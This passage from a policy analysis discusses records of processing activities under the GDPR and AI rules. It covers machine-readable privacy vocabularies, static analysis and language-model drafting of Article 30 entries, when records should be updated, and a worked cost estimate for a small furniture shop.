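Bonatti, Kirrane and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking*, give the example of a fitness company whose customers agree that it may analyse their biometric data to give them advice. The vocabulary classes heart rate as biometric data and averaging as analysis, so a program can work out that the company may average a customer's heart rate to give advice. If the company's record also listed advertising as a purpose, the program would flag it. Because the program only compares descriptions, it would not detect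 advertising that the company had left out of its record.

In 2020 the vocabulary had an exact match for only 14 of the 43 concepts that Ryan and colleagues had found in regulators' templates, and nothing for 11, including the source of the data. It has since grown a great deal, to 1,175 terms in the core vocabulary, according to W3C DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3*. It also has an extension for the AI Act. In May 2026 the volunteers who maintain it were still working on terms for datasheets and for transparency about AI use, according to the agenda of W3C DPVCG's *DPVCG Meeting 13 MAY 2026* (2026).

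### Can software draft an Article 30 entry?

Some of the facts in an Article 30 record are visible in a firm's software. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, could find, for example, that the lamp shop's order form sends email addresses to the mailing company. *Annotation-Based Static Analysis for Personal Data Protection* (2020) applies the technique to the GDPR, and *Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) uses it to help code reviewers find personal data. However, code rarely shows why the firm wants the data.

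Other tools start from text. K C and colleagues paid app users to write 50 descriptions of how they used an app, then had GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, pick out the processing activities. Its summaries had about 70% word overlap with the researchers' own. This approach helps a small developer that has no documentation, but users can describe only what they see on the screen, so they can't say which companies receive their data afterwards.

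Vietnamese law has required records of processing since January 2026. *Automated Extraction of Records of Processing Activities (RoPA) Using Hybrid RAG* (To, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on drafting these records from internal documents written for 32 invented organisations. The drafts contained only 50% to 55% of the words in the correct records. The models received about a fifth of each document at a time, which may explain part of the shortfall. A model running on a single graphics card did as well as one in the cloud, so a firm would not have to send its internal documents to another company.

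These tools can produce a first draft, but someone who knows the firm has to finish it. A busy owner may sign a fluent draft that omits much of what the firm does.

### When should the record change?

A law can require updates to the record at fixed intervals or after certain events. The EU requires them every six months for models that keep training on new data. Event-based updates work well for developers because software can detect the events. For example, if a new website appears in the manifest, the pipeline can create a new version of the record the same day.

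The law has to specify which events trigger the duty. The 2026 amendments apply the AI Act's high-risk rules to older systems only after "significant changes in their designs", and it is debatable whether replacing the language model inside a ranking program qualifies. A list of events, such as a new model, a new data source or a new purpose, would be easier to apply but would also cover trivial changes.

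Croissant has a versioning rule for datasets that keep growing. In a collection of share prices with one file per year, adding today's prices does not create a new version, but correcting an earlier year's prices does. Each file gets a fingerprint only once its year has ended. This is practical for people who download the data, but a training record would need one more rule, because an inspector has to know which prices a particular model learned from. The developer could save a fingerprint of the whole collection each time it starts training.

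For deployers, the most important event to record is a new use, but no software reports that an employee has started planning shifts with a chatbot. The furniture shop's employees found three new purposes a month and dropped three. If the owner asked them about their uses once a year, all 36 purposes in the record could be out of date by the next round of questions, compared with at most nine if the owner asked every three months. A sensible rule for deployers might therefore combine regular questions to employees with an immediate entry for any high-risk use.

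### What would it cost a small deployer?

The yearly cost of the furniture shop's record is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the hours per use and the hourly wage. Suppose the shop groups its purposes into 12 uses, such as "writing texts for customers". Regulators' shortest templates for Article 30 have 12 fields, so at five minutes a field, each use takes an hour. At the Commission's rate of €29.40 an hour, the record costs about €353 a year. The table shows how the cost changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

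| Assumption | Low | High | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses recorded | 2 (planning shifts and ranking applicants) | 72 (all 36 purposes, and 36 new ones during the year) | €59 to €2,117 |
| Hours per use | 0.25 (simple form) | 2.8 (34 fields, as in the longest template) | €88 to €1,000 |
| Hourly wage | €20 (junior employee) | €100 (consultant) | €240 to €1,200 |

The cost depends most on the number of uses, which depends largely on how the law defines a use. The GDPR never defined a processing activity, which did little harm because a small shop has only a few. For a chatbot, leaving "use" undefined could multiply the cost by 36. Combining all the low figures gives €10 a year and combining all the high ones gives €20,400, so supporters and opponents of a duty could each cite an estimate that favours their side.

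The formula leaves out the time spent discovering the uses. If the owner spends ten minutes with each of the 40 employees once a year, that adds about €196, even if the shop ends up recording only two uses. Limiting the duty to high-risk uses would therefore save less than the table suggests. If a lawyer spent an hour on each of the two high-risk uses, at €250 an hour, that would add €500, which is more than the basic estimate for the whole record. For the retailer with 2,000 employees, the ten-minute conversations alone would cost €9,800, so it would probably send out a questionnaire instead and get less reliable answers.
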